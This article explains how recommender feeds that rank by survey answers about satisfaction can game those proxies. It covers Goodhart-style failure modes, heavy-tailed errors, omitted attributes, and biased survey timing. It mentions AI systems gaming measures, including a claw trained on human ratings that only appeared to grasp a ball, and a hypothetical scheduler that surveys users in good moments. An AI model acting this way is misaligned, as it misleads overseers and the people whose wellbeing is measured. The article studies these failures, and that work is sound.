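# Proxy gaming of wellbeing metrics by recommender systems and feeds

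## How feeds use reports of mood and satisfaction

A recommender system is a program that selects content for a particular person, such as the posts on a social network, the next video or the stories at the top of a news app. Unlike a search engine, it often works without a query, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). Most large platforms order their content mainly by predicting what each person will click, watch or share. Since the late 2010s, several have also shown short questions beside posts or videos, such as "Is this post worth your time?", and used the answers to decide what people see next.

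Platforms ask users about their mood and satisfaction because a click is poor evidence that something did a person any good. An answer may be better evidence, but it is still a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the person's wellbeing. *Proxy gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve what it stands for, or that make it worse. A feed could collect happier answers every month and leave its users no better off. How this might happen depends a good deal on how the answers influence the feed.

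### From a pool of posts to an order

When someone opens an app, the platform has far more posts than it could score carefully. It first makes a quick selection of candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the person follows or posts that people with similar habits liked. A system called the *ranker* then scores the candidates and decides their order. For each candidate, it predicts how likely the person is to click, like or comment, and how many seconds they will watch. A formula called the *value function* combines these predictions into one score, and the app shows the posts from the highest score to the lowest.

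Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) write in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that the core of this formula is typically a weighted sum, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants. Most of the evidence comes from public documents, some of them leaked, or from what unnamed platforms reported at the workshop.

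In a hypothetical example, a feed scores each post by adding the probability of a like to five times the probability of a comment. A comedy clip has a 0.30 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.55. A notice about a bus strike has chances of 0.10 and 0.04, so it scores 0.30 and the clip ranks first. The platform then adds a third term, with a weight of one, for the probability that this person would call the post worth their time. If that probability is 0.40 for the clip and 0.70 for the notice, the scores become 0.95 and 1.00, and the notice ranks first. The platform can predict these probabilities from survey answers about other posts, so nobody needs to have answered a survey about either of these two.

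Platforms have no agreed way to set the weights. They often look for weights that maximise long-term *retention* (how often users come back), but Cunningham and colleagues explain that experiments must be so large and long that they can test only a small part of the possible combinations. Estimates from past data are more precise, but they are biased by differences between users that analysts cannot see.

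### Why platforms ask as well as watch

Ranking by predicted engagement (clicks, likes, comments, watch time) brings people back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, their average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. The ordinary feeds also took the quality of posts into account, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to engagement predictions.

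People engage with things they think poorly of. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts approach the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Similarly, in an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 cited by Cunningham and colleagues, users called posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two percent, "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often.

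Changing the behavioural measure only partly helps. In 2012 YouTube moved from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time, and reported that clicks dropped at first but retention rose in the long run. But according to Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, some video makers inflated watch time with misleading titles and increasingly extreme material, and YouTube eventually gave it less emphasis and adopted a wider range of metrics.

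In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan present a formal model of a user as two selves. An impulsive self takes whatever appeals at the moment, and a reflective self weighs whether the time is well spent. The platform wants to maximise the user's real benefit but observes only behaviour. A long session may mean that the content is good, or that the impulsive self keeps watching while the reflective self would rather leave. In the model, users can stay for hours and get very little from it, and a platform can raise engagement step by step until people abruptly quit. Some changes in content raise both engagement and benefit, but the platform cannot tell from behaviour alone whether it has made such a change.

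A survey is meant to capture what people want on reflection rather than on impulse. Hendrycks makes a similar case in economic terms, distinguishing *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from choices, from *stated preferences*, which people report. A smoker who wants to quit reveals a preference for cigarettes each time he lights one. Asked at some distance from the temptation, he would say something else, probably something closer to his lasting interests. Stated preferences also have faults. People overstate how much they recycle, for instance, and their answers can be manipulated. The distance from temptation matters too, since a question that pops up between two videos may well get an impulsive answer.

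Surveys can also represent users more evenly than engagement data, because a platform can survey a random sample, whereas a small minority of users produces most of the likes and comments. Survey answers can also clarify what a user liked about a post. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone likes a photograph of a celebrity at the Grammys, and the platform cannot tell whether they liked the ceremony, the artist or the dress.

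### What the questions measure

"Wellbeing" covers several quantities that can diverge. Momentary mood is how a person feels right now. Researchers measure it with phone apps that prompt people at intervals during the day, because ordinary surveys about emotion measure what people remember feeling. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of how their life is going, and Hendrycks notes that surveys of it typically focus on tangible things such as money, health and achievements. A person can be satisfied with their life and still have a miserable evening. Feeds mostly collect reports of satisfaction with a single item or a whole platform, which fall between mood and life satisfaction.

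*Item-level surveys* ask about one post or video. Facebook has asked users whether a post is worth their time or inspirational, and Instagram has asked whether a short video is entertaining or funny. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop said they already used such surveys. *User-level surveys* ask about a person's mood, life or overall experience of the platform. YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day, and Meta has long surveyed users to measure how many encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week. Two platforms at the workshop said they used product satisfaction surveys to judge new features or long-term progress.

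Measures of general wellbeing and life satisfaction appear in occasional studies but are hardly ever used in the daily operation of feeds. One reason is that an answer about someone's life can't be tied to a particular post. Another is that ranking changes have little measurable effect on such answers. Cunningham and colleagues put the effect on broad outcomes at typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, which is too small for most experiments to detect. They add that this does not show platforms have no effect on wellbeing, since an experiment on individual users misses effects on publishers, for example. Their catalogue includes a question about whether a post makes the reader angry, which is the closest it comes to momentary mood, but lists no feed that ranks posts by answers to "How do you feel right now?". In the practice they document, a feed "ranked for wellbeing"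 is usually ranked partly by predictions of users' opinions of individual items.

### The chain of stand-ins

The platform therefore makes three substitutions when it orders the feed. It uses a survey answer in place of a person's wellbeing, a predicted answer in place of the real one, and a weight in the value function in place of a judgement about how much the answer should count.

Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. Participants at the workshop had often found large differences between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". On five-point scales it is hard to get anything but a four or a five, and "worth your time" is too low a bar to do much to separate the good from the very good. YouTube responded with a scale of mostly superlative options, running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Answers can also improve while the product stays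 the same. Stray and colleagues cite research on placebo controls, which are settings that do nothing to the feed but may still raise users' satisfaction.

Platforms have to predict survey answers because they show surveys on only a tiny fraction of views. A *survey-prediction model* learns from the few answers and estimates the answer for every user and item. It works in the same way as a model that predicts likes, but it is often not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and real answers. Several platforms had noticed that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics.

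The weight on the survey term sets how many likes a predicted "yes" is worth. If staff tune it to maximise retention, the survey term becomes another way to bring people back. It may do that quite well, since multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey-prediction models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. Tuning for retention does not test whether the weight is right for wellbeing.

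Each of these steps can look sensible to the people who take it. Hendrycks gives the example of a company that wants long-term profit. Management turns this goal into quarterly sales, and the sales department turns that into the number of calls each representative makes. The representatives then make many short, useless calls.

### What counts as proxy gaming

In a feed that ranks by survey answers, gaming could take at least two forms. The ranker could fill the feed with *low-information content*, posts that are pleasant or easy to watch but convey little news, knowledge or practical help, because people rate them favorably right after seeing them. Or the platform could adjust its *trigger rule*, which determines who is shown a survey question and when, so that the question mostly reaches people at good moments. The average rating would then rise with no change in what people see.

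People sometimes tap the wrong star or answer in a hurry, but these random errors largely cancel out in the average over many thousands of answers. Gaming skews the average, because the system favours whatever inflates the answers and so produces more of it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

People sometimes game rankings on purpose, for example by reporting posts they merely disagree with, but a feed can also drift into gaming without anyone intending it. Hendrycks describes an experiment in which people watched pairs of clips of a simulated claw and chose the one where it seemed closer to grasping a ball. The software learned from their choices to place the claw in front of the ball, where it only appeared to be holding it. The raters were honest, but they could not tell the difference from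 one camera angle.

Whether a case counts as gaming can depend on how wellbeing is defined. A feed of pleasant trifles may serve users well if wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. But if wellbeing includes goods such as knowledge and relationships, whatever the person feels about them, the same feed may serve them badly even when they rate it highly. Stray and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to time: entertaining content may satisfy a short-term need, while informative content may bring longer-term benefits, including some to society.

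The term "proxy gaming" was in use in AI safety writing by 2021. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) set out a research agenda for machine learning. AIhub's summary of the paper, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), lists proxy gaming as a problem of alignment, the work of giving systems safe objectives and having them pursue those objectives safely. In a comment in the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks tied it to robustness, arguing that a model which encodes a proxy has to withstand the system that optimises against it. His textbook's examples of proxy gaming in feeds are watch time and time on the platform. The closest it comes to surveys is its discussion of AI systems that learn from human ratings, where he warns that raters may often mark down things that are inconvenient but true.

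### Four levels of objective

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective, so "the platform maximises satisfaction" could mean several things. One level relies on a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older version of the system for comparison.

| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether a team or the whole company is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
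| Team goal | Whether a team's changes over 6–12 months beat a holdout | Change in views, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release a feature after a trial of 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function | Which post goes first for one person | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Survey answers can enter at any of these levels, and so can gaming of those answers. In the value function, gaming happens automatically, because the ranker puts the posts that the survey-prediction model scores highest at the top, including those the model overrates. Launch tests involve staff decisions, since engineers try many changes and keep the ones that move the metric. A new rule for triggering the survey that caught people in good moments could pass as easily as a better selection of posts. When the survey is a team goal, staff also have time to reword the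 question. At the top level, executives decide which survey counts as success.

Staff choose question wordings with results in mind. Multiple platforms have experimented to find questions whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform could use this method to find an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way is not gaming in itself, and it may have made the question more useful for its purpose. But a question chosen because it tracks misinformation mainly measures misinformation, so a better score would be weak evidence that anyone's life had improved.

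## Theory: when raising a measure stops raising wellbeing

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply. Its relationships with the rest of the economy had been fairly predictable, but they then broke down. A blog post, *goodharts law* (2018), reproduces what appears to be the economist Charles Goodhart's account. He recalls that oil shocks and inflation might have explained some of the decline, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. He stated this as a general law at a conference in Sydney in 1975, intending it as a "humorous, throwaway line". The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

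The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. He presented a version of the paper in 1974, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem before Goodhart. One of his examples, which *Campbell's Law* quotes, is a police force whose superiors judge it by the share of crimes it solves. Officers leave some complaints unrecorded, or record them only after solving the case. A feed would do much the same if it asked for a rating only when the user was likely to be pleased.

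Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track once there is pressure to raise it. Campbell's law adds that this pressure can damage the activity being measured. For example, police judged by how many crimes they solve may press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit. A platform that chases a wellbeing survey score could therefore make the score useless without leaving users worse off, or it could harm them. Neither law gives the amount of pressure needed to cause these problems.

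### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures of a measure by what breaks its link to the goal. The four variants are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and several often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from random error. A ranker that picks the posts with the highest predicted ratings picks good posts and also posts that the survey-prediction model happens to overrate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that this is just irreducible error and beside the point of Goodhart's law, which the writer associates with things going wrong unexpectedly.

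In the extremal variant, strong selection picks items unlike those used to check the measure. Suppose a platform finds that in ordinary sessions, with two or three animal clips among the news and messages, each extra animal clip raises the user's rating. The ranker then assembles sessions of forty animal clips. The predicted gain in rating may not appear, either because the platform fitted a straight line to a curved relationship or because an evening of only animal clips is a different kind of experience. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

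Causal failure happens when a measure is correlated with a goal, but an intervention raises the measure without acting on what links the two. People with close friends on an app may see many birthday posts and also be happier with the app, but showing strangers' birthdays to lonely users won't give them friends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example in which long answers are better only because they tend to be more informative, so selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. An intervention can also change the measure directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. A new trigger rule would do this if it showed the wellbeing survey after a friend's message and never after a quarrel.

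Adversarial failure involves other people with aims of their own. Once video makers learn that a feed promotes clips rated "worth your time", they may end every clip by asking viewers to tap yes. Manheim and Garrabrant compare failures that come from incentives to the cobra effect, named after a story, which may not be true, that authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. They regard Campbell's law as closest to a variant without incentives, in which people see which measure the decision-maker uses and exploit it for their own ends.

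### The best of a thousand posts

A small calculation shows how much harm random error alone can do. Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate posts. Each has a true value V to the user, but the ranker has only a score M = V + E, where E is error. V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so an average post has V = 0.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. M has a variance of 2, hence a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. Value and error contribute equally to the variance of M, which means that on average half of any score is value:

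E[V | M] = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = M / 2

The top-scoring post therefore has an expected value of about 2.29. The best post in the pool has an expected value of 3.24, but the ranker can't identify it.

The user gets half the value the score indicated, which is still far better than a random post. Stronger selection also helps, and with 10,000 candidates the expected value of the top scorer rises to about 2.72. In this case the forum post's objection looks right, because the measure overstates the benefit but does no harm.

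*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat: "just use Bayes!" Here that means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the posts in the same order. The order changes only if the platform knows that its errors are larger for some posts than for others. For instance, if its survey-prediction model is less accurate for posts about politics than for posts about cats, the platform could discount the politics predictions more heavily.

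El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal value and normal error, the correlation between score and value among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent. If value has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, then the expected value of items scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

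(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

When c is negative, the ranker tends to overrate bad posts and underrate good ones, but selection can still help. With a = b = 1 and c = −0.5, the top post in the pool of 1,000 has an expected value of 1.62. Selection does harm only if a + c is negative, which requires error to vary more than value. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the top score is again about 4.58, but the post with that score has an expected value of −1.15.

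However, a + c is also the covariance of score and value across the whole pool. If it is negative, higher scores go with worse posts everywhere, and anyone who can judge posts independently of the score could notice this in a modest random sample. So when everything follows a bell curve, a measure that looks sound in an ordinary sample does not turn harmful among the highest-scoring posts.

### When a few errors are enormous

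Very large errors are almost impossible under a bell curve, but a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of wealth, occasionally produces values far larger than the rest. Suppose ten of the 1,000 posts, selected without regard to quality, have errors of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, perhaps because the model gives too much weight to some phrase in their captions. These ten take the top ten places, and their average value is 0, no better than that of a random handful. The top 100 contains these ten plus 90 posts ranked without such large errors, and its average value is about 1.15. A platform that shows only the top ten therefore gives users a worse feed than one that shows the top 100.

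El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove something similar when value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it and follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As the threshold for selection rises, the expected value of the selected items first climbs, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its level with no selection. Among the top scorers, score and value can become negatively correlated.

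To see why, take a post of value g that clears a threshold m. Its error must be at least m − g, so a worse post needs a bigger error. Under a power law, the bigger the minimum error, the further the actual error tends to overshoot it. The average score of such a post is

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

where β, which is greater than 3 here, sets how quickly the tail thins out. This average falls as g rises. Bad posts rarely clear the bar, but when they do, they tend to clear it by more and rank above the good ones. For β near 4 the correlation at the top can be as low as −0.5.

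El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 is enough to select the top 14% safely, but selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. That is a very high standard for a feed that shows a few dozen posts out of thousands. But the limit assumes power-law errors that are small compared with the differences in value, so it can't be applied to the correlation of around 0.2 that one platform reported for its survey predictions.

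Other distributions give different results. With an exponential error, which has a thinner tail, value levels off. If value also follows a power law but with a thinner tail than the error, the reversal may come very late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worked cases, it began only when selection reached about one in four million. If value has the thicker tail, the top scorers are the best items, and the measure works better the harder one selects on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice. Until someone does this work for survey-prediction models, it is hard to know which of these cases a feed resembles.

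Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but the top scorers fall below average only if the largest errors fall on bad posts. If the ten overrated posts in the example are all miracle-cure videos with a value of −2, the top ten posts are worth −2 each. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but has a thicker tail for worse items. Pushing up the score then drives expected value down without limit. A platform that compared the average size and spread of its errors on good and bad posts would miss the problem, because the errors differ only in the rarest cases.

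In another example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to fall on items of low value. Selection drives the expected value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. The damage therefore depends on which posts have the large errors as well as on how thick the tail is.

A survey term probably can't contain an error of 100 by itself, because a predicted probability of "yes" can't exceed one, though predicted watch time has no such ceiling. However, the true value of posts might have a long tail on the bad side if a few of them do serious and lasting damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, in a part of their discussion they describe as somewhat speculative, that when the measure is capped and the goal is not, the tail of the error is essentially the bad tail of the goal. If this holds for feeds, the posts to worry about are the rare ones that rate well and do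 great harm, such as a charming weight-loss video shown to a teenager with an eating disorder.

### What the measure leaves out

A measure can also be accurate but incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021, first presented in 2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world in which people care about several attributes, all competing for limited resources, but the system's objective includes only some of them.

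Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are finite, their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing extremely hard, so the designers give the system a proxy made up of revenue and engagement quality.

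The table follows one such feed. The starting values are illustrative, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade is good at first, because lowering diversity from 6.4 to 5.4 frees nearly 12 units of the budget, while raising revenue from 3 to 4 uses only 7. Near the end, lowering diversity from 2 to 1 frees just 3 units, while raising revenue from 6 to 7 uses 13. The proxy rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

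Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization of a proxy converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If the proxy omits diversity, for example, the system can keep giving up a little diversity, as long as some remains, and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. It can do this without representing diversity at all.

The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is stronger. Under two conditions, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, however low. The first condition, called compactness, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unattainable or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy it. The second condition is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough. A reviewer for NeurIPS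 (2020), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, wrote more simply that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if there is an arbitrarily bad region for it to reach. The NeurIPS meta-review also raised a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

An incomplete measure can still be useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small increases in a proxy raise true utility if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and the system sacrifices others only when doing so raises the proxy. Problems arise when the system keeps optimizing the same proxy after priorities have changed.

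### When an incomplete measure leaves people worse off

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak to guarantee that anyone ends up worse off. A mediocre feed might score 3 points on each of the four attributes, for a true utility of 12. Optimising the same proxy raises its true utility to the same end point, 14.1, so its users gain. Compactness holds here, but the floor of zero on each attribute limits the loss. The theorem predicts disaster only when the floors are low enough, and real floors might not be.

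Compactness is also too strong an assumption, since it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get for a person, and proxies could still fail long before the person reaches it.

Neth offers two replacements. Under one, *Minimal Balance*, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in every attainable state that is best overall. Optimising the proxy then can't lead to the best outcome. This conclusion is fairly modest. With the mediocre feed, for example, users end up at 14.1 when they could have had 20, but they are still better off than before.

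*Actual Balance* holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and any attainable state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The feed in the table satisfies this condition because, with community wellbeing at zero, the other three attributes can total at most 17.3, which is less than its starting total of 18.8. The mediocre feed does not satisfy it, since 17.3 is more than its starting total of 12.

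For a feed ranked by reported satisfaction, Actual Balance might mean that a feed with no news or practical help would serve people worse than the present one, however pleasant the rest of it was. Some people may disagree because they want pleasant evenings from an app, but researchers can investigate how such a feed would affect users' lives.

A survey answer is also closer to what Neth calls a correlated proxy, something people use because they believe it goes along with the goal. It isn't obviously a component of wellbeing the way diversity is a component of the feed's value. Neth shows that the theorem about omitted attributes still applies, because its proof requires only that the system can gain more of the proxy by giving up something else, not that the proxy is valuable in itself.

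Neth acknowledges that the critique has limits. His results concern the long run, with no estimate of how soon the decline begins, and the model leaves out strategic behaviour. Outside events may also keep a system from driving the omitted attributes to their minimum. For example, a feed might never get close to that minimum if users leave when it becomes dull.

Neth borrows the term "proxy failure" from a 2024 article by John and colleagues in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. As its title indicates, the article covers dopamine, performance metrics and peacock tails, and it calls proxy failure "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems". The word "risk" fits the formal results, since in each model the outcome depends on conditions that may not hold.

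### Conditions that evidence can test

Strong optimisation alone only makes results fall short of the measured scores, as the example with 1,000 posts showed. It leaves users worse off only when combined with at least one other condition: omitted attributes, heavy-tailed errors or feedback from the system to the measure. Feedback is partly an exception because it can distort the measure without strong optimisation. For example, a new trigger rule can inflate the average rating even if the ranking stays the same.

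1. The platform optimises hard. If gaming is at work, an outcome that plays no part in ranking should improve at first and then level off or decline as the platform gives the survey term more weight or lets the ranker choose from a larger pool. If it goes on improving at the highest weights in use, that feed has not reached the harmful range. Researchers have measured curves of this kind for chatbots, but a feed that gives surveys only a small weight may never show one.

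2. The measure omits things that matter and that compete for the same space. News, practical help and contact with friends should then shrink as ratings rise, and users should be worse off for the loss. Both parts need evidence. A feed with less news in it is not proof of harm if people get their news elsewhere.

3. The errors have heavy tails, and the largest ones fall on poor posts. The way to check is to collect real ratings and later judgements for the posts with the very highest predictions, since average accuracy across all posts reveals little about the top. If real quality keeps rising all the way up, the tails are harmless.

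4. The system changes the measure. It might alter who answers and when, what people come to want, or what creators make. A relationship that held before launch may then fail afterwards, and tests on old data can't detect this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. Changes in who answers are the easiest to detect. If ratings rise after a new trigger rule but stay flat among users whom the platform asks at random times, the rule has probably changed the answers without improving the feed.

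## Survey research: how the timing and choice of respondents change the score

Because platforms ask about so few sessions, the average answer depends heavily on which sessions they ask about.

### A higher score from the same sessions

Suppose an app's users would rate 60% of their sessions 4.2 out of 5 and the other 40% 2.6. If the app asks at random moments, the average rating is

0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 3.56

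The platform then adopts a trigger rule that puts 90% of the questions in good sessions, perhaps because the survey now appears only after someone has watched several videos to the end. The average becomes

0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 4.04

The score has gone up by almost half a point, and nobody is better off.

A platform that always surveys users mostly during good sessions will get a score that is too high, but the score could still show whether sessions are getting better. Comparisons over time become unreliable when the mix of surveyed sessions changes. A new rule for triggering the survey changes that mix, and a new ranker can change it too.

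### Undoing the skew with weights

A platform that knows how likely each session was to get a question can correct the average. The usual method is *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each answer by one divided by the probability of collecting it.

If 600 of 1,000 sessions are good and 400 are bad, and 90 of 100 survey questions appear in good sessions, a good session has a 15% chance of a question. Each answer from a good session therefore gets a weight of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. A bad session has a 2.5% chance, so each answer from one gets a weight of 1/0.025, or 40. With these weights, the 90 answers from good sessions represent all 600 good sessions, the 10 from bad sessions represent all 400 bad ones, and the weighted average is again 3.56.

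The correction makes the result less precise, because ten answers now determine 40% of it. By a standard approximation, the 100 weighted answers give about as much precision as 50 answers from a random sample.

Weighting cannot correct for sessions that have no chance of being surveyed. Suppose that in 100 of the 400 bad sessions, users are so disgusted that they close the app before a survey can appear. They would rate these sessions 1.1 on average and the other 300 bad sessions 3.1, so the bad sessions still average 2.6. Perfect weighting of the answers from the remaining 900 sessions gives an average of 3.83 instead of the true 3.56. The missing sessions have no answers to weight, and their weight would be one divided by zero. The platform can only work out that the true average lies between 3.55, if every missing session would be rated 1, and 3.95, if every one would be rated 5.

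*Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017), which reports a survey of Wikipedia readers, distinguishes three kinds of bias. Coverage bias arises when a survey cannot reach some people, sampling bias comes from the procedure for picking people, and non-response bias arises when some of those picked are more likely to answer than others. The researchers estimated each reader's chance of taking part from details such as country, time and browsing logs, and weighted the answers accordingly. A platform knows the sampling probabilities if it sets them itself, but it has to estimate how likely people are to respond.

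### Schedulers that learn when to ask

If a platform let a program choose when to survey users and rewarded it for high ratings, the program would learn to survey them during good sessions, even if no one designed it to. No published system appears to do this.

The nearest examples come from health research that tracks mood through phone prompts, a method called *experience sampling* or ecological momentary assessment. Because the prompts are a nuisance, several teams have trained software to time them better. The scheduler in *Quick Question* (2020) receives a reward for each answer, with larger rewards for faster replies. It receives a large penalty if the person dismisses the question and a small one if they ignore it for an hour. *Enhancing Performance and User Engagement in Everyday Stress Monitoring* (2024) uses a related method to decide whether to ask about stress, aiming to send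 fewer badly timed prompts and get more useful answers.

More recently, Ahmadi, Shi and Banad (2026), in *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model*, had models propose both the questions and how long to wait before asking them. Their evidence is still preliminary. One expert who was involved in the work preferred the full system's output in 15 of 20 decisive comparisons. All three projects aim for replies or useful information, not cheerful answers.

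Scheduling survey prompts to get more replies may raise reported mood even if it isn't designed to, because people seem to reply less when they are in a bad mood. In *Towards the Understanding of Receptivity and Affect in EMAs*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied 45 healthy adults in Leuven, Belgium, who wore chest and wrist sensors for ten days. Participants received ten prompts a day and answered 3,066 of 3,885. The researchers combined each reply's answers to 13 questions about feelings such as worry and cheerfulness into a score from 13 to 91, where higher means a worse mood. They estimated that prompting people when the sensor data suggested they would reply would improve the average reported mood by more than 3 points, or 0.29 standard deviations.

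That is about six times the 0.05 standard deviations that Cunningham and colleagues gave as a typical upper limit for the effect of ranking changes on broad outcomes such as wellbeing. The comparison is rough because the people and the scales differ. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a change in survey timing could easily hide a real effect of the feed.

Some of the 3-point gain may be model error. The researchers compared the moods people had reported with the moods a model predicted at the moments the scheduler would have chosen, without running the scheduler live. The model's typical error was 7.3 points, and for the prompts people answered, it predicted better moods than they reported.

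There is better support for the direction of the effect, which is that people miss more prompts when their mood is worse. When King and colleagues sorted the sensor readings into two groups by similarity, people missed just over 21% of prompts in one group and just under 15% in the other. When people did answer in the first group, they reported moods more than 3 points worse than in the second.

A follow-up proposes a remedy. The scheduler described by King, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-based Context-Aware EMAs*, scores each possible moment t as

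w_u × U(t)² + w_r × R(t)²

and sends the prompt when this is highest. R is the predicted chance of a reply. U is the uncertainty of a second model that predicts mood, which tends to be greatest for moods it has rarely met. The two weights, w_u and w_r, let researchers decide how much each should count. In old data from the Leuven volunteers and from people caring for a spouse with dementia, the score tended to be higher when participants replied and reported less common emotions. This scheduler would over-sample unusual moods on purpose, so its raw average would also need weighting.

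### Rules that staff choose

A rule for when to send a survey can unintentionally favour some users. LinkedIn sends certain surveys after a member does something specific, such as searching for a person. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) explains that surveying a fixed percentage of these members every day favours frequent users. At a daily rate of 1%, someone who searches on 20 days of the month has an 18% chance of getting the survey, while someone who searches on two days has a 2% chance. If frequent searchers like the search tool better, the score will be too high.

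LinkedIn gave everyone an equal chance of being surveyed by sampling members only the first time they performed the action in a month. But most of the surveys then went out in the first days of the month, when an outage or a big news story could distort the results.

Staff could also choose a trigger rule because it makes the product look good. In a well-known example, makers of phone apps first ask users "Do you like the app?" and show the store rating form only to those who say yes. In its guidance on in-app reviews, Google tells developers not to ask such questions before the form appears. Weighting could not correct ratings collected this way, because unhappy users never see the form.

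There appears to be no public evidence that a company running a large feed has chosen its survey trigger to inflate a satisfaction score. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a trigger chosen for a legitimate reason can also inflate the score.

### When the ranking affects who sees the question

The ranker can influence who gets surveyed even if staff never change the rule that triggers the survey. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the player, and viewers can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears only after someone has watched 7 seconds or half of the video, whichever comes first.

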